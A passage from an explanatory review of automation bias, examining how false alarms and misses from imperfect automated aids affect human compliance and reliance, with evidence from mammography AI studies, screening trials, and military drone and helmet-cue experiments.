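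If they are right, separate responses don't imply separate kinds of trust. An observer might comply because she trusts the system, and search unmarked areas less because she has learned how quickly targets usually turn up. However, their evidence on trust comes from participants' own ratings. False alarms were statistically linked to lower ratings, and lower ratings to lower compliance, which fits their account but doesn't prove that the loss of trust changed the behaviour.

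The one-way pattern that Dixon and colleagues found is also inconclusive, because a single process could produce it. Suppose that people have a single level of trust, which starts at 100. Misses lower it to 80, and false alarms, being more annoying, lower it to 50. Reliance weakens with any loss of trust, but compliance weakens only when trust falls below 70. Misses will then reduce reliance alone, while false alarms reduce both, even though only one process is at work. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that a single dissociation, in which one factor affects only one of two measures, can't rule out a single process.

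A double dissociation is stronger evidence of independence. If false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, a single level of trust cannot explain both results, because the error that lowered trust more would also weaken every response that the other error weakened. Chancey and colleagues found this pattern, but it rules out a single level of trust only if false alarms had no effect on reliance and misses had no effect on compliance, rather than effects too small to detect.

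Compliance and reliance can change in opposite directions for a single reason. In the gauge experiment, the miss-prone group agreed with correct alerts more often than the false-alarm group (100% against 93%) and with correct silences less often (82% against 92%). A single level of trust can't explain both differences, but a greater general readiness to report failures would, without two kinds of trust. Dixon and colleagues found no reliable difference in response bias between the groups, though with seven or eight students in each, they could easily have missed one. That possibility is a good reason to measure compliance and reliance against the unaided criterion, as Wiczorek and colleagues did.

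Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models using a task in which people searched images for an enemy target. They concluded that only a model with multiple processes could explain the results, and called the evidence conclusive. That claim is too strong for the literature as a whole because the crossovers vary so much between experiments. A model with two separate responses and some shared influence on both would fit most of the findings, but it could fit almost any pattern unless researchers specify in advance how strong the shared influence should be.

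### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. In their experiment, the group whose aid gave false alarms was slower and less accurate on the gauge than the group whose aid missed failures, and it tracked no better. It even overlooked more failures (about 7% versus 4%), although its aid had announced every one.

Wickens and Colcombe found the reverse with student pilots, who performed a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. In another, with different pilots, it made four times as many false alarms as misses. The pilots in the second experiment did better on both tasks. Their d' for detecting those aircraft was 3.38, compared with 1.89, and their average tracking error was 245, compared with 274.

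Differences in predictive value may explain some of the disagreement. In the main on-off version of the alert, lowering the threshold reduced PPV only from 78% to about 70% and raised NPV from 71% to more than 80%, so pilots could trust the alerts almost as much as before and could better trust the absence of one. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, the false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of only 56%. Still, Wickens and Colcombe admit that they can't fully explain such a large improvement in d'. They also compared two alerts that each produced both false alarms and misses, so their comparison doesn't test the effect of misses alone.

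Zhao (2019) concludes from two earlier studies that, in automated driving, misses seem to harm a driver's performance on other tasks more than false alarms do. The ranking therefore isn't settled even for people doing two tasks at once, who provide most of the evidence. In these studies, much of the harm comes from interruptions and from people diverting attention from the second task to check the system. A radiologist reading mammograms may have no such second task, though she does have other images waiting.

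The ranking also depends on the consequences of each human error and on how rare the targets are. Failures occurred on half of the gauge trials, and the miss-prone group knew that the aid would miss many of them, so those students had good reason to keep watching. An observer who sees one target in 100 images has much less reason to, and may get no feedback after overlooking it.

At 1% prevalence, lowering the example detector's threshold to mark 90% of targets instead of 75% would add one or two correct marks and about 150 false marks per 1,000 images, or roughly 100 false marks for each additional target marked. If observers accepted 11% of the false marks, as volunteers did in one of the mammogram experiments, they would make about 11 false reports for each additional target marked. That trade-off could be acceptable to someone who considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as an unnecessary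 recall, but not to someone who weighs the two errors equally.

This calculation assumes that people would respond to each mark as they did before. But the detector's PPV would fall from 7% to 3.5%, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that their results may not hold when targets are so rare that most alerts are false. If radiologists began to dismiss the marks without looking, they could miss some of the cancers that the lower threshold was meant to catch.

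## Evidence from radiology

Radiologists who used early computer-aided detection (CAD) had to dismiss many marks. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that the R2 ImageChecker had marked around 90% of cancers in earlier evaluations, but also placed an average of two marks per case.

Studies of these readers use sensitivity and specificity, which differ from d'. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader recalls for tests, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that the reader does not recall.

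### What happened with older CAD

Specificity fell after American clinics adopted CAD. Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* describes a 2007 study in which Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined more than 429,000 mammogram results from several centres. Biopsies rose by 20%, and many of the extra ones were on women without cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging, most radiologists rejected the conclusion that CAD did more harm than good, although prominent critics of the study agreed that misuse of the software was a worry. Clinic-wide figures can't show whether radiologists ordered the extra tests because they accepted false marks or because they became more willing to recall patients in general.

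Other researchers studied what CAD left unmarked. *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004) compared several cueing conditions and found lower detection in unmarked areas. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases on which the software had failed. Twenty British readers used CAD to judge 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. For 20 of the 30 cancers (half of them, according to the abstract), the software had marked either nothing or the wrong place. All the readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it failed on only about 30% of cancers, and the researchers tried to hide the change from them.

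The 20 readers with CAD recalled 52% of the cancers. This might have been because the cases were hard, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers had significantly higher sensitivity, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had not marked correctly. The comparison is weakened because readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. However, 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so the group with CAD would be expected to do better.

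Readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the CAD output. If CAD caused the extra misses despite this instruction, readers may have done the unaided search less thoroughly, or they may have noticed a doubtful feature and dismissed it when CAD did not mark it.

A trial in which 50 readers judged cases with and without CAD found no net effect on detection. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis of the same data found that CAD helped detection in some cases and harmed it in others, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. These effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

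### Scores as well as marks

Commercial systems based on deep learning have since replaced this software. They learn what cancer looks like from large collections of past mammograms.

The scores that these systems give to marked regions, and often to whole examinations, complicate the distinction between compliance and reliance. With older CAD, a radiologist had to infer from an unmarked film that the software had found nothing. A newer system may display a low overall score, which explicitly indicates that cancer is unlikely. It may also circle a region but score it only 10 out of 100, which draws the radiologist's attention to the tissue while giving a reason to dismiss it.

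### Wrong advice about a category

The clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories, which are standard ratings that help doctors decide what to do next, to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

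| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers manipulated the suggested category, not where the radiologists were directed to look, although the display could also show a heatmap. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how advice sways judgement, but very little about whether radiologists skip unmarked tissue. A suggested category that is too high can lead to a commission error and one that is too low can lead to an omission error, but the experiment counts both as incorrect ratings.

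The drop from 80% to 20% compares accuracy on mammograms with right suggestions to accuracy on mammograms with wrong ones. Without an unaided baseline, it does not show how much of the difference was harm done by wrong advice. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, then wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones would have raised it by 20.

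The drop also does not show that the readers gave the suggestions too much weight. A reader who accepted every suggestion in the last 40 mammograms would have been right on 70% of them. If the rates in the table held for those 40, the very experienced readers were right on about 71% and the inexperienced ones on about 62%, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

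Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make, and that no patient depended on the readings. The review also describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. Some apparent automation bias may just be how doctors take advice from any source when they are unsure.

### Does experience protect readers?

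In the BI-RADS experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. However, the very experienced group had only five members, and the experiment did not test how they responded to false location marks.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did test this, by having nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Some of the false marks were on harmless structures that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a vessel branches. The table shows how often readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable.

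| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Here, false marks strongly affected the inexperienced readers but had no visible effect on the very experienced ones. Judging from the numbers, each group probably had three readers, so one unusual reader could have changed the pattern. Also, a rating other than "unremarkable" means only that the reader had some suspicion, not that they reported an aneurysm.

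Deference is only one reason inexperienced readers change their minds after seeing AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their ratings. Some said the AI had shown them a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. Neither reason was clearly more common. But when residents changed only their confidence in a rating, they mostly cited trust in the AI.

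These results concern people who have seen a mark or suggestion and must decide whether to believe it. Knowing what harmless tissue looks like helps with that decision. It is less clear that experience would keep them from missing an unmarked cancer, because they first have to look at that part of the image.

### Ten NHS readers with an AI system that erred

In *Automation bias in action*, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026, Adnan Taib and colleagues tested readers on both kinds of system error. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system that marked every region it scored 10 or higher on a scale of 0 to 100.

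The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI system got wrong. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and falsely marked 14 cases that had none. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 had cancer and six did not. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, so the median reader found ten of them alone and five or six with AI. The readers and cancers were the same in both conditions, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the fall.

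The readers' median specificity on the falsely marked cases rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI, so the median reader correctly passed five or six of the 14 women instead of three. This is the opposite of over-compliance, because the readers made fewer false reports when the software had marked healthy tissue than when they saw no marks.

### Why false marks seemed to help

Low displayed scores may have reassured readers who were already worried about a patch of tissue. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram from the study, on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

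If so, the study tested something different from the laboratory mammogram tasks, where the red boxes carried no score. It would show that experienced readers respond sensibly to a weak warning, but they might still follow a false mark with a score of 90.

The false marks also could have raised false recalls by at most 21 percentage points, because unaided readers already recalled 79% of the women in these 14 cases. That rate was higher than their recall rate for the cancers that the AI missed. The tissue that misled the software evidently looked suspicious to people as well.

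A third possibility is that the readers had become more cautious about recalling anyone by the second round. They recalled fewer women in both sets of cases, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. In the signal-detection model, the fall in false recalls from 79% to 61% corresponds to a criterion shift of about half a standard deviation. The same shift would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 52%, so the missing marks would account for only 13 points of the 32-point fall in sensitivity.

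That calculation is rough because it treats group medians as if they came from one reader. It also assumes that whatever made the readers pass more falsely marked cases affected the missed cancers too. If low scores on the marked tissue reassured them, there is no reason to subtract anything, and the whole 32 points could be due to reliance on the AI.

The study's fixed order makes this hard to settle. Every reader worked unaided first and with AI six weeks later, so other changes over that time could also have affected the results. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* has the same order and gap. Memory of particular mammograms is an unlikely cause, since remembering a cancer should help a reader find it again. But the readers had practised on the test by the second session and might have approached it differently. The British CAD trial avoided the problem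 by randomising whether each reader saw the cases first with or without marks. With a fixed order, the 26 correctly marked cancers offer a partial check, because readers who had become less willing to recall in general should have recalled fewer of those too, unless the marks offset that reluctance.

### What the readers looked at

The eye tracker recorded fixations, or pauses of the gaze on one spot. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On falsely marked cases, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the falsely marked cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a comment from the researchers that agrees with the abstract, describing "a quicker, more superficial review of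 FP prompts" (false-positive prompts). When the AI was right, its marks did not change how readers fixated.

Taib and colleagues conclude that readers missed cancers because they searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area. That may be so, but the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Such a small reduction in search could explain the loss of sensitivity only if most of the lost fixations would have landed on the cancers. Readers may also have required stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in unmarked tissue, which need not change the fixation rate.

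### How far the result carries over to screening

Forty of the 60 women in the test had cancer. In North American screening, about four in 1,000 women do, according to an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The AI's errors were also far more common than they would be in a clinic.

The AI classed 20 of the 60 cases as free of cancer, but 14 of those had cancer, so its negative predictive value was 30%. A reader who knew this should have searched the unmarked mammograms harder than the marked ones. In a clinic, where cancer is rare, the value would be close to 100%, so the readers may have relied on the AI about as much as would make sense there, but that was far too much for this set of cases.

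The test is still informative, because a system can get worse without its users knowing. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to a system working well might overlook a change after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. In a British study by Google, the NHS and Imperial College London, the AI's false positives doubled when radiologists began using a different mammography machine, according to tportal's *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*, a Croatian news report. A rise in missed cancers would be harder to notice than this rise in false positives.

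The study had only ten readers and 14 cases of each kind, though the readers seem to have behaved consistently. The p value for the fall in sensitivity was 0.002. If the researchers ran the exact form of their test on the ten readers' paired scores, this is the lowest possible value, and it occurs only when all ten scores change in the same direction. The result is good evidence about these 14 cancers but weaker evidence about other cancers that an AI system might miss, and the study used only one company's software. The readers also had little experience of working with AI. With practice, they might learn to search unmarked tissue more carefully, or they might come to trust the system more.

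### A narrower search with better results

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues also tracked eye movements in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), but found that AI improved performance overall. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system that scored regions from 1 to 100.

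| | Unaided | With AI | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

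The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. It measures how well readers separate the two across all thresholds, so it can improve clearly even though neither sensitivity nor specificity did.

With AI support, the radiologists spent a second longer on lesions and covered about a seventh less of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is a fair description when the AI has marked the cancer. But if the AI has not marked it, a radiologist who covers less of the breast is less likely to look in the right place. Observers in the laboratory letter search also covered less of the display when they had marks, and they missed more of the unmarked targets.

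Readers did not find the lesion any sooner with the AI. It seems to have mainly affected how long they examined a suspicious area after finding it, perhaps because they looked at the image before switching on the markers. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers says that high scores prompted radiologists to take a more careful second look and that low scores probably reassured them. This makes it more plausible that low scores also reassured the NHS readers, although her study used a different system.

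The radiologists might have done better still by relying on the AI more. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe points out that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists who used it. On this set of cases, they gave a good system too little weight, as people usually do in laboratory experiments. The NHS readers, however, would have gained by giving their system less weight, and a radiologist can't tell from a single mammogram whether she should rely on the AI more or less.

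### Gains in real screening

A week after the NHS study appeared, *Radiology* published a study of AI in routine use by Matthew McCabe and colleagues. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, compared with 3.76 under the earlier standard of care. AI did not significantly change the detection rate of breast specialists, who found 4.76 per 1,000 with it.

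Specialised practice in breast imaging probably helps explain who benefited, since a specialist already finds many of the cancers that an AI mark would reveal to a generalist. Years of practice do not explain it, because the general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the 35 specialists had 11.

The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%. That is about 13 more recalls and 1.2 more cancers found per 1,000 examinations, or 11 additional recalls for each additional cancer. The share of recalls that turned out to be cancer increased by 15%, but more women without cancer had to return for tests.

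Not all of this can be credited to marks on the image, because in this workflow a breast specialist also reviewed examinations that the AI flagged as suspicious but the first radiologist had not recalled. The radiologists knew about this second check, which may have affected how many women they recalled. McCabe works for DeepHealth, the company that makes the software. The researchers had no data on missed cancers, so they could not measure omission errors.

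The Swedish MASAI trial, which followed up missed cancers, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez adds that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with 44% less reading work. The trial provides much stronger evidence of a benefit than a reader study can, but it tested a whole way of organising screening, not the marks alone.

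AI support does not always improve the final decision. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a radiologist. Final sensitivity was 85.2% and specificity 79.5% when the AI read first, compared with 90.7% and 83.6% when a radiologist did. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists were about equally sensitive, but the AI flagged many more women without cancer. Final sensitivity may have been lower after the AI because its frequent false alarms led second readers to dismiss correct flags (the cry-wolf effect), or because they trusted its negative results too much.

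Professionals sometimes reject correct AI warnings. According to tportal, doctors who settled disagreements between a human reader and the AI in the British study with Google dismissed cancers that the AI had correctly identified in 93 cases, often because they were unsure how it had reached its conclusion.

### How a net benefit can include a cost

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, compares the NHS study with the study of general radiologists. He thinks that both results are real and that the human reader explains the difference between them. The readers matter, but the share of cancers that the AI marks can explain the difference even if the readers in the two studies were alike.

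The table shows how much sensitivity on marked cancers has to rise to keep overall sensitivity unchanged if sensitivity on unmarked cancers falls by 32 points, as it did for the NHS readers. It uses the same weighted average as the letter-search example.

| Share of cancers the AI marks | Sensitivity lost across all cancers | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |
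| 80% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 90% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

The first row matches the NHS test set, in which the AI marked 26 of 40 cancers. Readers could break even on that set only if they had been missing at least 17% of the marked cancers when working alone. With a system that marks 90% of cancers, they would need only a modest gain on the marked cancers to break even.

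The results from Gommers and colleagues are consistent with a loss of this size. If their AI marked 90% of the cancers and the radiologists lost 32 points on the rest, a gain of about ten points on the marked cancers would produce the 5.5-point overall improvement they found. A gain of ten points was possible because the radiologists missed 18% of all cancers unaided. However, the 32-point figure comes from a test set with many AI errors, so the real loss on unmarked cancers may have been much smaller.

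A radiologist may recall some healthy women because of false AI marks and clear others because the AI rated them as low risk, so specificity can stay at 98.5% while both effects occur. In the MASAI trial, radiologists may have recalled different women in the AI group than they would have without AI.

In a screening trial, a drop in detection of cancers the AI left unmarked would be very hard to see. The MASAI figures imply that about eight women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that was found at screening or appeared before the next round. If the AI left 10% of these cancers unmarked and sensitivity to them fell by 32 percentage points, screening would miss about one more cancer per 4,000 women, in a trial where screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 overall.

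That loss would still harm the women affected, most of whom would not be the women who benefited. A trial could estimate it by running the AI on the control group's mammograms after radiologists had read them, without showing those radiologists the results. This would identify the cancers that the AI would have left unmarked, and researchers could compare how many of those the radiologists found in each group.

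## Evidence from military monitoring and target search

A radiologist can usually spend another minute on a mammogram, but the ground in a drone operator's view keeps moving off the screen. Suppose that each piece of ground stays visible for 20 seconds, and the operator spends seven seconds checking a false alert. Some of the ground will leave the screen in that time. The operator could also have inspected about 21 objects, at the rate of a third of a second per object that Warden and colleagues calculated for a room search.

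Operating several drones differs from standard tests of sustained attention because the operator has to keep switching between subtasks, with support from automation (Wohleber, 2019, *Vigilance and Automation*). A bad alert on one subtask can therefore harm performance on another. Studies of radiologists reading one mammogram after another don't measure this effect.

### An adversary can change what a cue is worth

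Unlike a tumour, an enemy may deliberately hide from the software. Predictive values depend on prevalence and on how well the software separates targets from non-targets, and an enemy can change both. The table applies the earlier example detector, which marks 75% of targets and 10% of non-targets, to 1,000 camera scenes. In the last column, camouflage has reduced the share of targets marked from 75% to 40%.

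| | Quiet area (1% of scenes contain a target) | Vehicles move in (10%) | Camouflaged vehicles move in (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a cue | 107 | 165 | 130 |
| Chance that a cue marks a target | 7% | 45% | 31% |
| Targets left unmarked | 2 or 3 | 25 | 60 |
| Chance that an unmarked scene contains a target | 0.3% | 3% | 7% |

From the first column to the last, the operator sees about a fifth more cues, while the number of unmarked targets rises from two or three to 60. An operator who learned on quiet days that unmarked scenes are almost always empty would get little warning that this had changed. The same reliance on the software could therefore be sensible one week and excessive the next.

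Decoys affect compliance instead. If the adversary in the middle column put decoys in 100 of the empty scenes, and the software marked them as often as it marks real targets, the chance that a cue marks a target would fall from 45% to 33%. Operators might then follow cues to decoys or stop trusting the cues, and either would help the adversary.

### Three jobs and one alarm

Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and their colleagues at the University of Illinois tested imperfect alarms in a drone simulator. One person flew the drone to a series of command targets, circled each one, steered a camera to inspect it and answered a question about it, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. Along the way, the pilot had to spot small, camouflaged targets on the ground. The pilot also had to watch gauges for system failures, with an aid that sounded an alert when it detected one.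 The aid did not mark anything on the ground.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) report two experiments of this kind, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms went with poorer performance on the gauges, and misses with poorer performance on the other jobs. They concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent. In a more cautious report on the same data, written with Jason McCarley, they say that false alarms appeared to affect both, but that the measures of the other jobs were too insensitive to provide strong evidence.

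Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups: one without an aid, one with a perfect aid and two with aids described as 60% reliable. There were ten gauge failures in all. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

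The 60% figure understates how reliable these aids were, because it counts four errors against ten failures and leaves out all the time when the aid was correctly silent. If the published counts are right, nine of the 12 alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were true, as were seven of the eight from the miss-prone aid. The pilots did not know these numbers, but the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect.

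In the table, workload is heavy when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target, and light otherwise.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures reported, light workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to report a failure, light workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Gauge failures reported, heavy workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
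| Time to report a failure, heavy workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until the first look at the gauges, heavy workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Camouflaged ground targets found, light workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of gaze on the camera view, light workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, light workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

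When workload was light, pilots caught every failure and all three aids made them faster. But when pilots were busy, both imperfect aids left them worse at monitoring the gauges than pilots who had no aid.

### Slow to answer a true alert

Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms heard an alert for nine of the ten failures, yet under heavy workload they reported only 42% of the failures. Most of their misses must have come from not acting on a true alert, as in the cry-wolf effect. These pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, about four times as long as the other two groups with aids. A failure lasted only 30 seconds, so a pilot who finished inspecting a target before checking the alert could easily run out of time.

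Three false alarms seem too few to cause this much distrust. The instructions may have contributed, since these pilots expected false alarms before they heard any.

It is harder to explain why they did worse than pilots without an aid. They may have stopped checking the gauges while busy, because the aid rarely missed a failure, and then put off responding when it sounded. That would combine high reliance with low compliance. The gaze shares cover only periods of light workload, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

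Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid first looked at the gauges 11.5 seconds later than pilots with the perfect aid, and reported the failure about 18.5 seconds later. Wickens and colleagues infer that these pilots spent the remaining seven seconds or so checking that the alert was true. But the gauges had green and red zones and were easy to read, so seven seconds is a long time for a check. The pilots may instead have glanced at the gauges, gone back to the camera and looked at the gauges again later.

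The subtraction is also rough because the two measures do not seem to cover the same failures. Pilots without an aid reported a failure after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked at the gauges after 19, which is impossible if both averages come from the same events. The comparison among the aided groups does not have this problem, and the large difference in how soon those groups looked at the gauges is the study's clearest evidence of reduced compliance.

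Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges promptly when they heard an alert, but they reported only 58% of failures when busy. Wickens and colleagues do not separate the failures the aid announced from those it missed, so the number of omission errors is unknown. If the aid announced seven in ten failures during busy periods too, pilots who responded to every alert would have reported at least 70%. Either the pilots overlooked some announced failures or the aid's misses occurred mostly in busy periods.

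### Where the pilots looked

The perfect aid let pilots look at the gauges less than half as much and at the ground more. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than pilots without an aid did, but this did not help them detect failures. Meyer's account predicts this loss of reliance on the aid.

The false-alarm-prone aid fits less well. When it was silent, nearly always nothing was wrong, but pilots using it still watched the gauges almost as much as pilots without an aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the pilots generally suspicious of the system. Results from the later experiment with the hard-to-read gauge suggested the same.

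These gaze results are suggestive at best. Judging by the statistics, most analyses covered about 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The published p values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, only the drop in gauge-watching with the perfect aid would pass the usual 5% threshold. Each group's published gaze shares also add up to between 104% and 111%, so small differences between shares mean little.

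Pilots found 89% of ground targets without an aid and 61% with the miss-prone aid, a drop that looks serious but could be chance (p = 0.10). Wickens and colleagues presume that pilots found fewer targets because they looked at the camera view less, but the pilots' gaze on that view fell by only about a tenth. If detection had fallen in proportion, they would still have found 81% of the targets. Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the camera view more than any other group, but found slightly fewer targets than pilots without an aid.

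These overlooked targets were not omission errors. The aid never marked ground targets, so pilots had no reason to assume that unmarked ground was clear. The aid's errors on the gauges may have diverted attention that pilots needed for the search, which would be a separate problem from the two that arise when a system cues the search itself.

### When the aid searches for the targets

In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) used the unreliable aid for the target search. The aid looked for military targets alongside the operator, who found the task very difficult. The researchers varied the aid's threshold and told operators to prioritise either the search or another task. The gauges had a perfect aid, according to Dixon and colleagues' summary of a 2005 version of the study.

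An aid with a reliability of only 60% improved performance here, although the eye-tracking study cites about 70% as the threshold below which an aid stops being useful. These findings may not conflict, because how much a weak aid can help depends on how well people do without it.

Signal detection theory shows why. If an observer and an aid have independent evidence, and the observer can see all of the aid's evidence and combines it perfectly with their own, then

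combined d' = √(d'(observer)² + d'(aid)²)

Suppose half of the scenes contain a target, and the aid is right about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.5. An observer who is also right 60% of the time could reach 64% with the aid. An observer with a d' of 3 could improve only from 93.3% to 93.6%. A simple cue would add less in both cases because it does not show how strong the aid's evidence is. The second observer has so little to gain that even slight distraction or misplaced trust would make the aid harmful. A fixed reliability threshold is therefore a poor guide for designers, because an aid's benefit also depends on how well the observer performs alone.

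The eye-tracking study cites Maltz and Shinar's 2003 research on cued target search for a similar expectation that automation has larger effects when the unaided task is harder. Wickens and Colcombe cite the same research when they warn that a low threshold can produce the cry-wolf effect.

In the search experiment, the aid's type of error determined whether paying more attention to the search was worthwhile. Priority instructions had larger effects with the miss-prone aid. When the aid was prone to false alarms, directing attention to it made the human and the system together perform worse. A plausible explanation is that operators used the extra attention for their own search when the aid was miss-prone and for examining false cues when it was prone to false alarms. Confirming this would require records of where operators looked.

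Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms also disrupted the operators' other job at least as much as misses did, and they mention similar effects in a simulation with several drones. This is further evidence against full independence, and it comes from a system that searches a scene for targets instead of monitoring a gauge.

### Cues on a soldier's helmet

Soldiers increasingly receive computer-generated cues through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on their view, as Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) describe in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. Military researchers have studied such cues since at least 1998, when Michelle Yeh, Wickens and a colleague wrote *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a report on helmet displays for the US Army Research Laboratory.

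A helmet display saves the wearer from looking down at a hand-held device, but it clutters the part of the scene where targets may be. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments on this trade-off. An earlier account of the work, *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), explains that participants had to detect and identify targets hidden in terrain and give their azimuth, or compass direction. The first experiment varied how precisely a cue gave the target's position, and the second added clutter.

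Warden and colleagues describe an experiment in which soldiers received cues to possible enemies. The cues were right 85% of the time and appeared either as an arrow on a helmet display or as a signal on a hand-held one. The helmet cue helped soldiers more when it was right, but misled them more when it pointed to something that was not a target.

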